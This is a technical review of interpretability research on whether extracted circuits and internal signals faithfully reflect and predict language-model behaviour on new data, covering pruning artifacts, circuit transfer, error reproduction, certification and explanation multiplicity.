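Part of the explanation may be layer normalization, the step that rescales a vector to a standard size. Suppose the full model's final vector has length 10 and a component of 2 in the direction that favours the correct answer. Rescaling the vector to length 1 shrinks that component to 0.2. Pruning might leave a vector of length 0.5 with a component of 0.4, which rescaling increases to 0.8. The circuit would then favour the correct answer four times as strongly as the full model, even though its component was only a fifth as large before rescaling.

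To prevent this, the researcher ran the full model on each input, recorded its scaling factors, and used them in the circuit. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. They generalized better to same-gender sentences in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one. The researcher tuned the pruning settings only once for each model and task, so a lucky or unlucky choice could have affected all 100 runs. Rescaling therefore explains some of the small circuits, but preventing it does not reliably produce faithful ones.

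The researcher blamed the pruning method and drew no conclusion about sparse training itself. The replication also differed from the original work in using zeros instead of averages. Zeros gave smaller circuits, but the researcher later thought that averages might have given more faithful ones, though with about 100 nodes even for the pronoun task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) provides separate evidence in favour of sparse training. It reports that many of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

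A researcher who works on splitting up weights suggested another way pruning can give misleading results. Suppose three nodes add 2, 5 and −5 to the score for the right answer. The full model's total is 2, and so is the total of a circuit that keeps only the first node. The other two nodes do matter, since removing only the 5 would lower the total to −3 and make the answer wrong, but the test misses this because removing both leaves the total unchanged. With thousands of nodes, a search can find sets of deletions whose effects cancel in whatever way the task requires.

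The proposed remedy is to delete random or deliberately harmful subsets of the supposedly unnecessary nodes, as Bushnaq and colleagues do when they train their decomposition of weights. The search for harmful subsets needs limits, because it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting small random effects on a particular input. One solution is to require the same deletions across a whole batch of inputs. The test should then catch nodes whose effects merely cancel each other, but it may miss the wrong pronoun rule, because a circuit for that rule could be robust to every deletion on opposite-gender sentences.

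### Carrying a circuit to a variant of its task

These problems also occur outside small sparse models. Rai and colleagues studied four tasks in GPT-2, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote 32 variants that kept the task but changed the wording, complexity or subject matter, such as using letters instead of names. For each variant, they extracted a circuit containing 5% of the model's edges and tested it on another variant of the same task. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit scored lower than the second variant's own circuit by more than the expected sampling noise.

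| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with two or more names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Faithfulness sometimes fell sharply, even between questions that most people would consider the same task. In the box task, the prompt lists several objects with their boxes and then asks what is in one of the boxes. For Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit extracted from questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

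The reason may differ from the one in the pronoun experiment, where the full model applied the right rule to both kinds of sentence and the circuit misrepresented it. Here, the model itself may use different components for different variants, so a circuit can be accurate for one variant and irrelevant to another. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) reports a related pattern in Gemma 2 2B. Across 64 kinds of addition problem, defined by the number of digits in each operand, the ranking of the most important edges changed substantially. The model's accuracy often changed too, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points depending on which operand was longer. If the model had learned a single rule for addition, the order of the operands should not matter.

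A high score does not show that a circuit represents a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed equal numbers of addition and box prompts and extracted one circuit from Llama 3.1-8B. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as circuits extracted for each task separately. But the separate addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the separate box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 15% were also in the addition circuit only, 55% in the box circuit only, and 28% in both.

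One suggested method is to group prompts by which edges matter for each one, then extract a circuit from each group. This separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. In the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random groups.

Circuits with different edges can still behave alike. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on the task of copying a repeated sequence, using tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and a mixed control. The circuits differed in their edges, but edges found in only one band helped in the others too. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Circuits for repeated sequences also transferred in every case in the table above.

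Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. The tests correctly separated the two mechanisms. Researchers can't infer such a difference from different circuit diagrams alone, so they have to run each circuit on the data used to find the other.

Researchers also have to test the exact circuit they found. Many evaluations keep all of a node's outgoing connections if the circuit includes any of them. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

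### Right answers without the mistakes

A circuit can fail to match the model even on ordinary prompts when the model makes mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested circuits for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, which chooses the wrong name on 0.9% of prompts. They compared a well-known hand-traced circuit with circuits from three automatic methods. When they replaced the deleted signals with averages, the circuits agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of its correct answers but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors.

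The hand-traced circuit reproduced 15.2% of the model's errors, but because errors are rare, it still agreed with the model on about 98.8% of inputs. The task has only two possible answers, so whenever the circuit missed an error, it gave the correct name. It therefore overestimates the model's accuracy, as the one-hot proxy did on deeply nested brackets. If new data made the model err more often, an auditor relying on this circuit might miss most of the additional errors.

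The rarity of errors does not fully explain why circuits preserve them less often than correct answers. In a set of science questions, Gemma 2 2B got 38.4% of the prompts used to extract the circuit wrong, yet the circuit preserved 80.3% of the correct answers and only 54.4% of the errors. On the name task, giving errors half the total weight during extraction raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

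Circuits may also agree with the full model less often on its errors because errors have smaller margins and are therefore more fragile. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing right and wrong answers with similar margins. In one Llama circuit, this adjustment lowered agreement on correct answers from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% agreement on errors, so fragility could explain the whole gap there. But on the name task, a gap remained for every circuit tested.

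The hand-traced circuit failed to reproduce most of the model's errors, largely because it lacked some of the model's components. The researchers searched for attention heads to restore and added 63, each at a particular position in the sentence. On 26,000 new prompts, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, compared with 14.2% for the original circuit, and its agreement with the model on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Circuits extended with random additions of a similar kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors.

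Some of the restored heads carried information about the object that one person gives to the other. Restoring the heads had made the circuit reproduce the full model's errors on 137 more prompts. When the researchers replaced the object information with information from a sentence about a "snack", the circuit gave the correct name again on 107 of them. The object therefore influences whom the model names as the recipient, although it should not. The original circuit left this influence out, perhaps because it does not help with the task.

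Not every circuit had this weakness. On a task about documenting Python functions, one automatically extracted circuit reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

A better search will not help if the score rewards the wrong circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of equal size from the same model. They asked which had the better faithfulness score on one set of prompts, measured by how closely its probabilities matched the model's, and which more often gave the model's answer on another set. (For one task, comparing years, they counted valid answers instead.)

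Among circuits found by four automatic methods on four language-model tasks, the worse circuit got the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. These figures come from the mildest test, which replaced deleted signals with signals from other prompts. The practical effect was small, because the circuits wrongly rated better were worse by only about one to two percentage points on average.

Replacing the signals from removed parts with zeros could make the score much less reliable. Among circuits that the researchers made by editing a known circuit for comparing years, the score ranked the worse one higher in 4.4% of pairs when the replacements were signals from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. In the latter case, the higher-ranked circuit was worse by an average of 25.5 percentage points. This is another reason for caution about circuits pruned with zeros, including those in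 the replication.

Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to the artificial inputs that a circuit receives when everything around it changes. A circuit that works well on those inputs may score well even if it doesn't resemble the model's usual computation. To test this, they chose 100 pairs of circuits that the score had ranked wrongly and restored some of the model's original signals around both circuits in each pair. For 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking, including on new prompts. They tried up to 50 sets for each pair, so the result shows that artificial inputs can cause wrong rankings but doesn't provide a ready-to-use fix.

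The measure of which circuit is better also relies on replaced signals, so it doesn't independently show how the model works. Both sets of prompts were of the same kind, so the score can mislead researchers even on familiar data.

### What a certified circuit guarantees

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address the instability of circuits directly. They run an extraction method on 1,000 random subsets of the data and keep a component only if it appears in nearly all the resulting circuits. This gives a mathematical guarantee. With 99.9% confidence, every component they keep would remain in the circuit if someone added, removed or replaced up to $r$ examples in the original data, where

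$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5 - \tau)}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

$p$ is the probability of dropping each example from a subset, $\tau$ is the required share of subsets, and the brackets mean rounding down. In the main image experiments, $p$ was 0.6 and $\tau$ was 0.95, so $r$ was 1, meaning the guarantee covered a change to one of the 50 images used for each circuit. In some language experiments $r$ was as high as 59, but only because each subset contained about one prompt on average.

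The certificate covers which components belong to the circuit, not how the circuit behaves. In the pronoun experiment, certification might have exposed the disagreement between runs. But a method that found the wrong rule every time could also pass certification, because removing or swapping opposite-gender sentences would never reveal the mistake.

The researchers also tested their circuits on new kinds of images and described the results as better generalization. They extracted one circuit from a standard classifier for each of 100 image classes and measured each circuit's accuracy on images of its class. The last column below applies the upper limit on agreement from section 3.

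| Images | Full model | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits | Highest possible agreement between certified circuits and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar photographs | 78% | 83% | 95% | 83% |
| Blurred photographs | 57% | 72% | 92% | 65% |
| Unusual settings and poses | 20% | 73% | 93% | 27% |
| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% | 13% |

On the photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time and the full model 7%. Certification made the circuits more accurate on these images but less like the model. The circuits and the model must have given different answers on at least 87% of the images, so the circuits would be a poor predictor of the model's behaviour on them.

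Each circuit's accuracy is hard to interpret because the researchers tested it only on images of its own class. A crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100%. Removing the parts of the network that recognise other animals could therefore raise the score without making the circuit better at recognising crocodiles.

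## Can studying a model on familiar data predict what it does on new data?

In some cases, researchers can predict how a model will handle new data by looking inside it while it processes familiar data, without using a proxy. Two research teams have done this but disagree about why it worked. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, made good forecasts from attention patterns that the models did not always need. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, made their best forecasts from features that cause the model's answers.

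### One training set, two rules

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of round brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. Under the nesting rule, the closing brackets must also never outnumber the opening ones, reading from left to right. Half of the training strings satisfied both rules, like `(())()`, and half satisfied neither, like `()))`.

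The rules disagree about the string `())(`:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` |
| Opening minus closing brackets so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The total at the end is 0, so the string is valid under the counting rule, but the −1 at the third position makes it invalid under the nesting rule. Li and colleagues tested every model on 1,000 strings that, like this one, satisfy only the counting rule. The training data contained no such strings.

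The models had one to three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. They also differed in weight decay (a training setting that penalises large weights), random starting weights and the order of the training data. All were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but they disagreed widely on new ones. Sixty-six models followed the counting rule perfectly. Twenty-eight gave the nesting rule's answer at least 90% of the time, and only three of those gave it every time.

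Eighteen one-layer models followed neither rule on the new strings. They classified a string as valid if it began with an opening bracket. This shortcut would have misclassified half of the invalid training strings, so the models can't have relied on it for familiar data. The researchers suspect that it was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. If so, a mechanism with no visible effect on familiar data can determine a model's answers on new data.

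### Attention patterns that go with nesting

The models give their answer at a marker that ends the string. Li and colleagues examined where each head attends from this marker on familiar strings. They called a position a violation if the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones up to that point, like the third position in the table. A head tracks violations in a string if it attends more to every violation than to any other position, or less to every violation than to any other position. They called a head hierarchical if it tracked violations in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

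Most hierarchical heads were of two types. Violation-detecting heads always favour violations. Sign-matching heads favour violations if the last bracket is a violation, and the other positions if it is not. Among models with hierarchical heads, 81% had the sign-matching type, 9% the violation-detecting type, and 8% both.

The resulting forecast is that a model with at least one hierarchical head on familiar data will mostly follow the nesting rule on new data. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, the forecast was right for 96% of those with such a head. About a third of the models that mostly followed the nesting rule had no such head, so the forecast missed them. Those models may have matched brackets with nearly even attention, which Wen and colleagues had proved possible.

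Li and colleagues also tested forecasts for held-out models. They scored each method by its AUC, which here is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind.

| Basis of the forecast | AUC for randomly held-out models | AUC for models with an unfamiliar training setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
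| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the results of models with the same settings are already known, they therefore predict how a new model will turn out better than its attention patterns do. The attention patterns become useful when nobody has tried that combination of depth and weight decay. Even then, forecasts based on them put a pair of models in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

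### Removing the patterns

To test whether the models need these patterns, the researchers forced every head to attend equally to all earlier positions. On the new strings, models with violation-detecting heads then followed the nesting rule less often, as expected, but models with sign-matching heads followed it more often. The sign-matching heads' attention had been interfering with the rule it seemed to indicate. Changing one head at a time, or replacing each attention pattern with its average, gave similar results.

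For this comparison, however, the researchers sorted the heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they sorted them by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. This may be partly because some heads change type. Every new string ends with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a sign-matching head should favour the positions that are not violations. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations instead. A researcher with only familiar data could not have known which heads would do this, or which removals would help.

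Ablation results on familiar data gave little indication of the results on new data. Evening out the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (ρ = 0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backup mechanisms that compensate for the loss on familiar strings but are unreliable on new ones. This may also help explain why circuits found by pruning generalize differently from the full model.

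### From statements to questions

Li and colleagues found a similar marker in 79 larger models, each with about 19 million parameters, trained to turn English statements into questions. A typical training example turns "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules produce the same question here, but they produce different questions for a sentence like "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main one gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

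The researchers looked in the first three layers for attention heads that give the main auxiliary more than 20% of their attention just before the question begins. In 59 of the 79 models, at least one head did so on 80% or more of the familiar sentences. The published precision and recall imply that 45 of these 59 models mostly moved the main auxiliary in new sentences, compared with 8 of the other 20. A forecast based on the heads would have been right for 57 models (72%), slightly better than the 53 (67%) from predicting that every model would mostly move the main auxiliary.

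These models differed essentially only in their random starts and the order of their training data, so training settings can't explain the correlation. The heads also don't seem to drive behaviour on new sentences, since ablating them changed it by less than one percentage point on average. All 59 models remained perfect on familiar sentences after the ablation.

### Checking one step in one model

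Huang and colleagues predicted whether a language model, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would answer a particular prompt correctly. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, requires a known algorithm for the task. In one task, a version of the Mary-and-John task, the right answer is the name that is not repeated. The algorithm first determines whether that name came first or second, a value the researchers call the position variable, and then outputs the name in that position.

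The researchers first find where the model stores this variable. A search procedure uses pairs of familiar prompts that the model answers correctly to look for certain directions in the model's activations. Copying the activity along these directions from one prompt to another must change the answer as the algorithm requires. For the name task, they used 256 directions at the second mention of the repeated name, in layers 9 to 12.

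Suppose that the familiar prompts use common American names and a new prompt uses the names of Chinese poets, written in Chinese. It says that Li Bai and Du Fu were working at the school and that Li Bai decided to give a book to someone. The right answer is Du Fu, so the position variable should be "second". The check then works as follows:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and record its activity along the position directions.
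2. Choose a familiar prompt that the model answers correctly, in which Anna and Tom were working at the café and Tom decided to give a letter to someone. The answer is Anna, so the position variable is "first".
3. Run the model on this familiar prompt, but overwrite its activity along the position directions with the recorded activity.
4. See whether the answer changes from Anna to Tom, the second name. If it does, the model had computed "second" for the new prompt. If it does not, the signal was wrong or unclear.
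5. Repeat this with other familiar prompts. The share of expected answers is the score, and a high score means that the model's answer to the new prompt is probably right.

If the rows of a matrix $Q$ are the position directions, the third step replaces the familiar prompt's activation with

$$r = (I - Q^\top Q)\, r_{\text{familiar}} + Q^\top Q\, r_{\text{new}}$$

The first term keeps everything outside the position directions, and the second brings in the recorded activity along them.

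Zhang and colleagues ran circuits in place of GPT-2 on a similar name task, and the circuits reproduced few of the model's mistakes. The researchers point out that a circuit can't explain the model's failure on a prompt if the circuit answers that prompt correctly. Counterfactual simulation avoids this problem because its signal comes from the full model as it processes the prompt in question.

### How well the check works

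Huang and colleagues used the name task and four others, in which the model had to judge whether a price was within a range, name the country a city is in, answer multiple-choice questions, or obey an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter. They changed the prompts for each task in two ways, such as adding typing errors or switching to another language. Half of the answers in each test were right and half were wrong.

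Counterfactual simulation was the best method in 8 of the 10 changed settings, and it raised the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier baselines. These baselines used either the model's confidence in its answer or probes trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. On the name task with Chinese names, counterfactual simulation had an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the best confidence score and 0.607 for a probe on the last token of the prompt.

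Counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence scores grew as the changes became more disruptive. In one version of the country task, the prompt first gave two example cities from the same country, then asked about a city in a different country. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy fell by a percentage point, to 89%, and the best confidence score (0.933) performed about as well as counterfactual simulation (0.932). With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%. The best confidence score dropped to 0.739, but counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

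How well the method works depends on the algorithm that researchers can supply. The multiple-choice questions cover 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to international law, and the only known step they share is choosing an option. On familiar questions, confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation (AUC 0.810 versus 0.785).

Counterfactual simulation also predicts only whether an answer is right. On the name task, a wrong answer is nearly always the other name, but on the country task it could be any of more than 150 countries. The near-perfect result on names is mainly a test of the principle, since anyone who knows the algorithm can find the right name by reading the prompt. The country task is closer to a practical use because checking the answer requires outside knowledge.

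All the changes left the task the same. Huang and colleagues count a change as a shift if it alters details the algorithm ignores, partly because researchers often can't see a model's training data. They also chose changes that made the model less accurate. The results therefore show that the method can detect when a known procedure breaks down, but not that it could anticipate a procedure the model uses only on new data, like the first-bracket shortcut in Li and colleagues' one-layer models.

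### Causes and markers

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. Li and colleagues argue that a feature can predict behaviour well without causing it. They compare their approach to genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to people's response to painkillers without assuming that hair colour affects pain. Their position is a form of instrumentalism, the view that scientific theories are tools for predicting observations, whether or not the things they describe are real.

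The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues compare many models, while Huang and colleagues compare many prompts given to one model. Whatever in training leads a model to the nesting rule may also give it hierarchical heads, so the heads can indicate the rule without helping to carry it out. Within a single model, if the answer depends on the position variable, an error in that variable will usually make the answer wrong, whether the names are American or Chinese. A signal that only accompanied right answers on familiar prompts may not do so on new ones, because the answer doesn't depend on it.

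Still, some of Huang and colleagues' results don't support always preferring causal features as predictors. Some features in early layers strongly affected the answer but were poor predictors of whether it would be correct, probably because the model computes them properly even when it goes on to answer incorrectly. And when the researchers rephrased the name task, a probe on activity outside the position directions reached an AUC of 0.749, compared with 0.665 for a probe on the position directions.

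Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) defend the causal side more generally in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They reject the pragmatic view that good performance on a well-chosen test task is enough. They argue that success on the test is evidence about other data only if it rules out explanations of the model's internals that would also pass the test but fail elsewhere. This objection has some force against Li and colleagues' forecasts, which became less accurate under new training settings.

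But a causal experiment on familiar data can leave the same doubt. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model whose training data contain male doctors but no other men and no female doctors. One neuron causes the model to choose the masculine form in Spanish. Researchers could confirm this by intervening on the neuron and still not know whether it represents "doctor" or "male", because the two always occur together. A sentence about a male teacher would separate them, just as `())(` separates counting from nesting. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, that an intervention that makes a model refuse harmful requests under the tested conditions will not necessarily work against new attempts to get around the refusal.

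### What if there is only one model?

Auditors usually have one model to assess, which makes a correlation across models hard to use. Measuring it requires many comparable models whose behaviour on the new data is already known, and nobody will train hundreds of copies of a leading language model to get them. An auditor could measure the correlation in small models and apply it to a large one, but that is a much bigger step than the change in training settings that lowered the AUC to 0.73. Li and colleagues warn that individual heads may matter less in larger models, and that outside artificial tasks it is harder to know which patterns to look for.

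The auditor can instead look for inconsistencies within a single model. Without using other models, Sun found that Gemma 2 2B relies on different connections for different kinds of addition problem. But Sun measured the model's accuracy on the same kinds of problem used to find the circuits, so this comparison did not test a prediction about a new kind of problem.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) announces a competition that tests such forecasts on much harder tasks. It has 180 olympiad-level mathematics problems, and the organisers plan to use at least eight strong models. Entrants are given a problem that a model has solved and have to predict whether the model will still succeed after specified changes, such as different numbers. The organisers tried two simple methods on one model with 8 billion parameters. A probe on the model's activations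 reached up to 58% accuracy, and a method based on its confidence while reasoning reached up to 69%, where guessing would give 50%. These figures varied by about 8 and 10 percentage points respectively between rounds of testing. Neither method uses a known algorithm for the problem. Counterfactual simulation would need one, and it is much harder to supply for an olympiad problem than for a repeated name.

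### A failure that researchers saw coming

Knowing a mechanism in detail can also suggest a specific mistake the model might make. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model counts the characters in the current line, compares the count with the length of earlier lines, and computes whether the next word will fit. Some attention heads help by attending back to the previous line break, where the count starts.

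In one of their prompts, lines have at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51 characters, counting the space before the word. The model correctly starts a new line, giving the line break a probability of 0.79.

Gurnee and colleagues then examined what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. In files that record changes to computer code, some of these heads attend to the symbols `@@`, which mark a place where it may make sense to restart the count. This suggested that the heads would also attend to `@@` in ordinary prose, and that this would disrupt the count. When the researchers put `@@` into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads did attend to it, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly.

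To check whether any odd insertion would have this effect, the researchers tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Most pairs lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and a line break usually remained the top prediction. A few pairs disrupted the prediction badly, and most of these seemed to come from code. Pairs that diverted more of the heads' attention also tended to change the prediction more. Inserting `@@` also led the model to answer wrongly when the researchers asked it directly to compare the lengths of two pieces of text.

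This forecast is more informative than the others because it specifies an input, a mistake and a reason for the mistake. However, the researchers could not have made it from line-wrapped prose alone. They found the clue by studying the same heads on a different kind of text, where the symbols were already familiar to the model.

Gurnee and colleagues also based their description of the mechanism on a limited range, lines of up to 150 characters. They found that the model represents the character count as a position along a twisting curve, which resembles a helix when plotted in three dimensions. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports how well an idealised helix fits the character counts in a language model. The helix explained 69% of the variance for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% for counts from 20 to 300.

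## What evidence would support a claim about how a model behaves in new situations?

A report of how well the helix fits means little without the range of character counts, and claims about proxies need the same care. A researcher who has tested a proxy might claim any of the following:

- The proxy matches the original model on the inputs tested.
- The proxy will match the original on a stated wider class of inputs, such as all bracket strings with a maximum depth of 20.
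- The proxy reaches its outputs by the same steps as the original.

Each claim needs its own evidence.

### What each claim requires

Researchers can show how often a proxy agrees with the original on the tested inputs by counting matches. If they drew those inputs at random from some class, they can also use the count to estimate agreement on the rest of that class. Suppose the proxy matches the original on all of $n$ random inputs. If the true rate of disagreement were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^n$, which is below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/n$. A perfect score on 20,000 random strings is therefore good evidence that the proxy disagrees on fewer than 0.015% of strings from the same generator, but it is no evidence about strings from a different generator.

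For a wider class, researchers can sample from that class or, if it is small enough, test all of it. There are about 3.7 million bracket structures with up to 14 pairs, and a computer could easily run a tiny bracket model and its proxy on one string of each. (This would still cover only one choice of bracket types per structure.)

Images vary continuously, so nobody can test them all, but a proof can cover infinitely many. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, join a network and its circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verification program then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a tolerance $\delta$ near any of the chosen images $x_j$:

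$$\lVert z - x_j \rVert \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \lVert f_{\text{circuit}}(z) - f_{\text{model}}(z) \rVert \le \delta$$

Circuits that researchers had checked only on samples could stop matching the model after extremely small changes to an image. The proof rules this out only within a distance $\epsilon$ of images the researchers already had, so it doesn't show that a circuit would match the model on a new kind of scene.

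Even agreement on every possible input would not show that a proxy and the original network follow the same steps. Hadad and colleagues give a toy example in which a network receives two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and combines six components by XOR. The first component equals $x_2$, two others equal $x_1$, two equal $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and the last is always 0. Each equal pair cancels, so the network outputs $x_2$.

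A circuit that keeps only the first component always outputs $x_2$. A circuit that combines one copy of $x_1$ with one copy of $x_1 \oplus x_2$ also always outputs $x_2$. Both circuits match the network on all four possible inputs, but they share no components.

Matching steps on familiar inputs also don't guarantee matching outputs on new ones. Suppose a bracket model and its proxy both compute the current depth and then look for the latest opening bracket at that depth, but the model treats every depth above 10 as 10. On strings no deeper than 10, all their intermediate values are equal, and copying a value from one such string to another has the same effect in both. At depth 12, the proxy still finds the right bracket, but the model confuses depths 10, 11 and 12. Knowing the steps helps us predict behaviour on new inputs only if the model still takes those steps there.

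Establishing which steps a model carries out is hard even on familiar inputs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does. In their example from neuroscience, a zebra finch's song breaks down at once when researchers temporarily silence one region of its brain, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover their song. The sudden silencing also disrupts other regions, so the loss of song does not show what the silenced region itself does. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state what operation they think a component performs, then predict which quantities later in the computation an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged.

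### Is faithfulness just agreement on new data?

Some people don't mind giving up the claim about steps. The reader who objected to the XOR transcoder example thought unfaithfulness mattered only if it led to wrong predictions. The researchers replied that two networks could multiply all numbers correctly using different methods, and no test of their answers could distinguish them. For example, one might compute 12 × 3 by adding 12 three times, while the other might multiply 2 by 3 and 10 by 3 and add the results.

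The example shows that the two ideas of faithfulness differ. Someone who wants only the answers could use either network in place of the other, but the difference matters to someone who wants to modify or audit a network. If an engineer removes the part that multiplies single digits, the network that uses the school method fails, but the one that uses repeated addition still works. An auditor may need to know how a model reached a decision, for example where regulations ban the use of protected characteristics, a case Lee and colleagues mention.

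It is also unrealistic to assume that the networks agree on every input. A network with a fixed number of layers can add 12 only a limited number of times, so repeated addition should fail for large multipliers. Someone who knew the network used repeated addition could predict this failure without testing a large multiplier. Nobody can test every input, so even a reader who cares only about predictions has a reason to study the steps a network takes.

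*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a way to make the disagreement precise, which is to treat an explanation as a simplified model used to answer a stated set of questions, with a stated measure of error. One set might contain only questions about what the network outputs for a given input. Another might also include what it would output if someone changed an activation. The two multiplying networks are equivalent for the first set but not for the second. If a researcher calls a proxy "faithful" without stating the questions, readers can't tell which set the claim covers.

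A claim about how a model behaves in new situations should be judged by the model's outputs on new inputs. The steps of the model's computation are evidence about outputs that nobody has observed yet, and their usefulness depends on how well researchers can identify them.

### Many explanations can pass the same tests

Researchers might hope to identify a bracket model's algorithm by inspecting its attention or its weights. Wen and colleagues proved that neither is enough. They considered two-layer networks whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. Let $s(q, k)$ be the score that a query at bracket $q$ gives to a key at bracket $k$. If such a network predicts optimally on strings of every length, then for every matched pair, with opening bracket $a$ and closing bracket $b$, the difference

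$$s(q, a) - s(q, b)$$

must be the same for every closing bracket $q$. This allows the contributions of a matched pair to cancel. The condition restricts only the difference between two scores, so it leaves a great deal of freedom. The even attention that section 4 described satisfies it, and so do many other patterns with no visible relation to nesting.

A single weight matrix can be just as uninformative. Wen and colleagues proved that deleting weights from a large enough random transformer can turn it into a close approximation of any given smaller one. The large network has spare layers, so the layers it uses can be at different depths. Two networks that behave differently can therefore have identical weights in any one chosen matrix, and a researcher who studied only that matrix could not tell them apart.

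It was more useful to measure a property of the whole computation, namely how fully the brackets in a matched pair cancelled each other out. Wen and colleagues trained networks on strings of fewer than 28 brackets and tested them on strings of 400 to 500. Networks with less complete cancellation tended to do worse on the long strings. Wen and colleagues then penalized networks during training when balanced brackets at the start of a string changed the predictions for the rest. This improved both the cancellation and the accuracy on long strings.

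Studying the whole network doesn't always lead to a single answer, though. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough to try every possible circuit, and 85 circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They also looked for ways to interpret each circuit by reading its neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations. They found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in total.

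They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. A place counted as a match only if swapping internal values between inputs always had the effect expected from the algorithm. Both algorithms had matches, 159 in total. In a larger set of networks, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one interpretation.

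XOR has only four inputs, so it is an easy test to pass. Networks that had to compute several logic functions at once had fewer valid explanations, although the decline stopped at about four functions. More demanding behaviour may therefore reduce the number of valid explanations in real models too. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes tests of every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

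Having several circuits may be harmless if they all do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that even repeated searches of Pythia models with the same kind of data produced different circuits, but that these circuits performed the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, reports that varying seven defensible choices in the analysis produced circuits that were not interchangeable. The two studies varied different things, so both results may be correct, and researchers who find several circuits can't assume that the differences are harmless.

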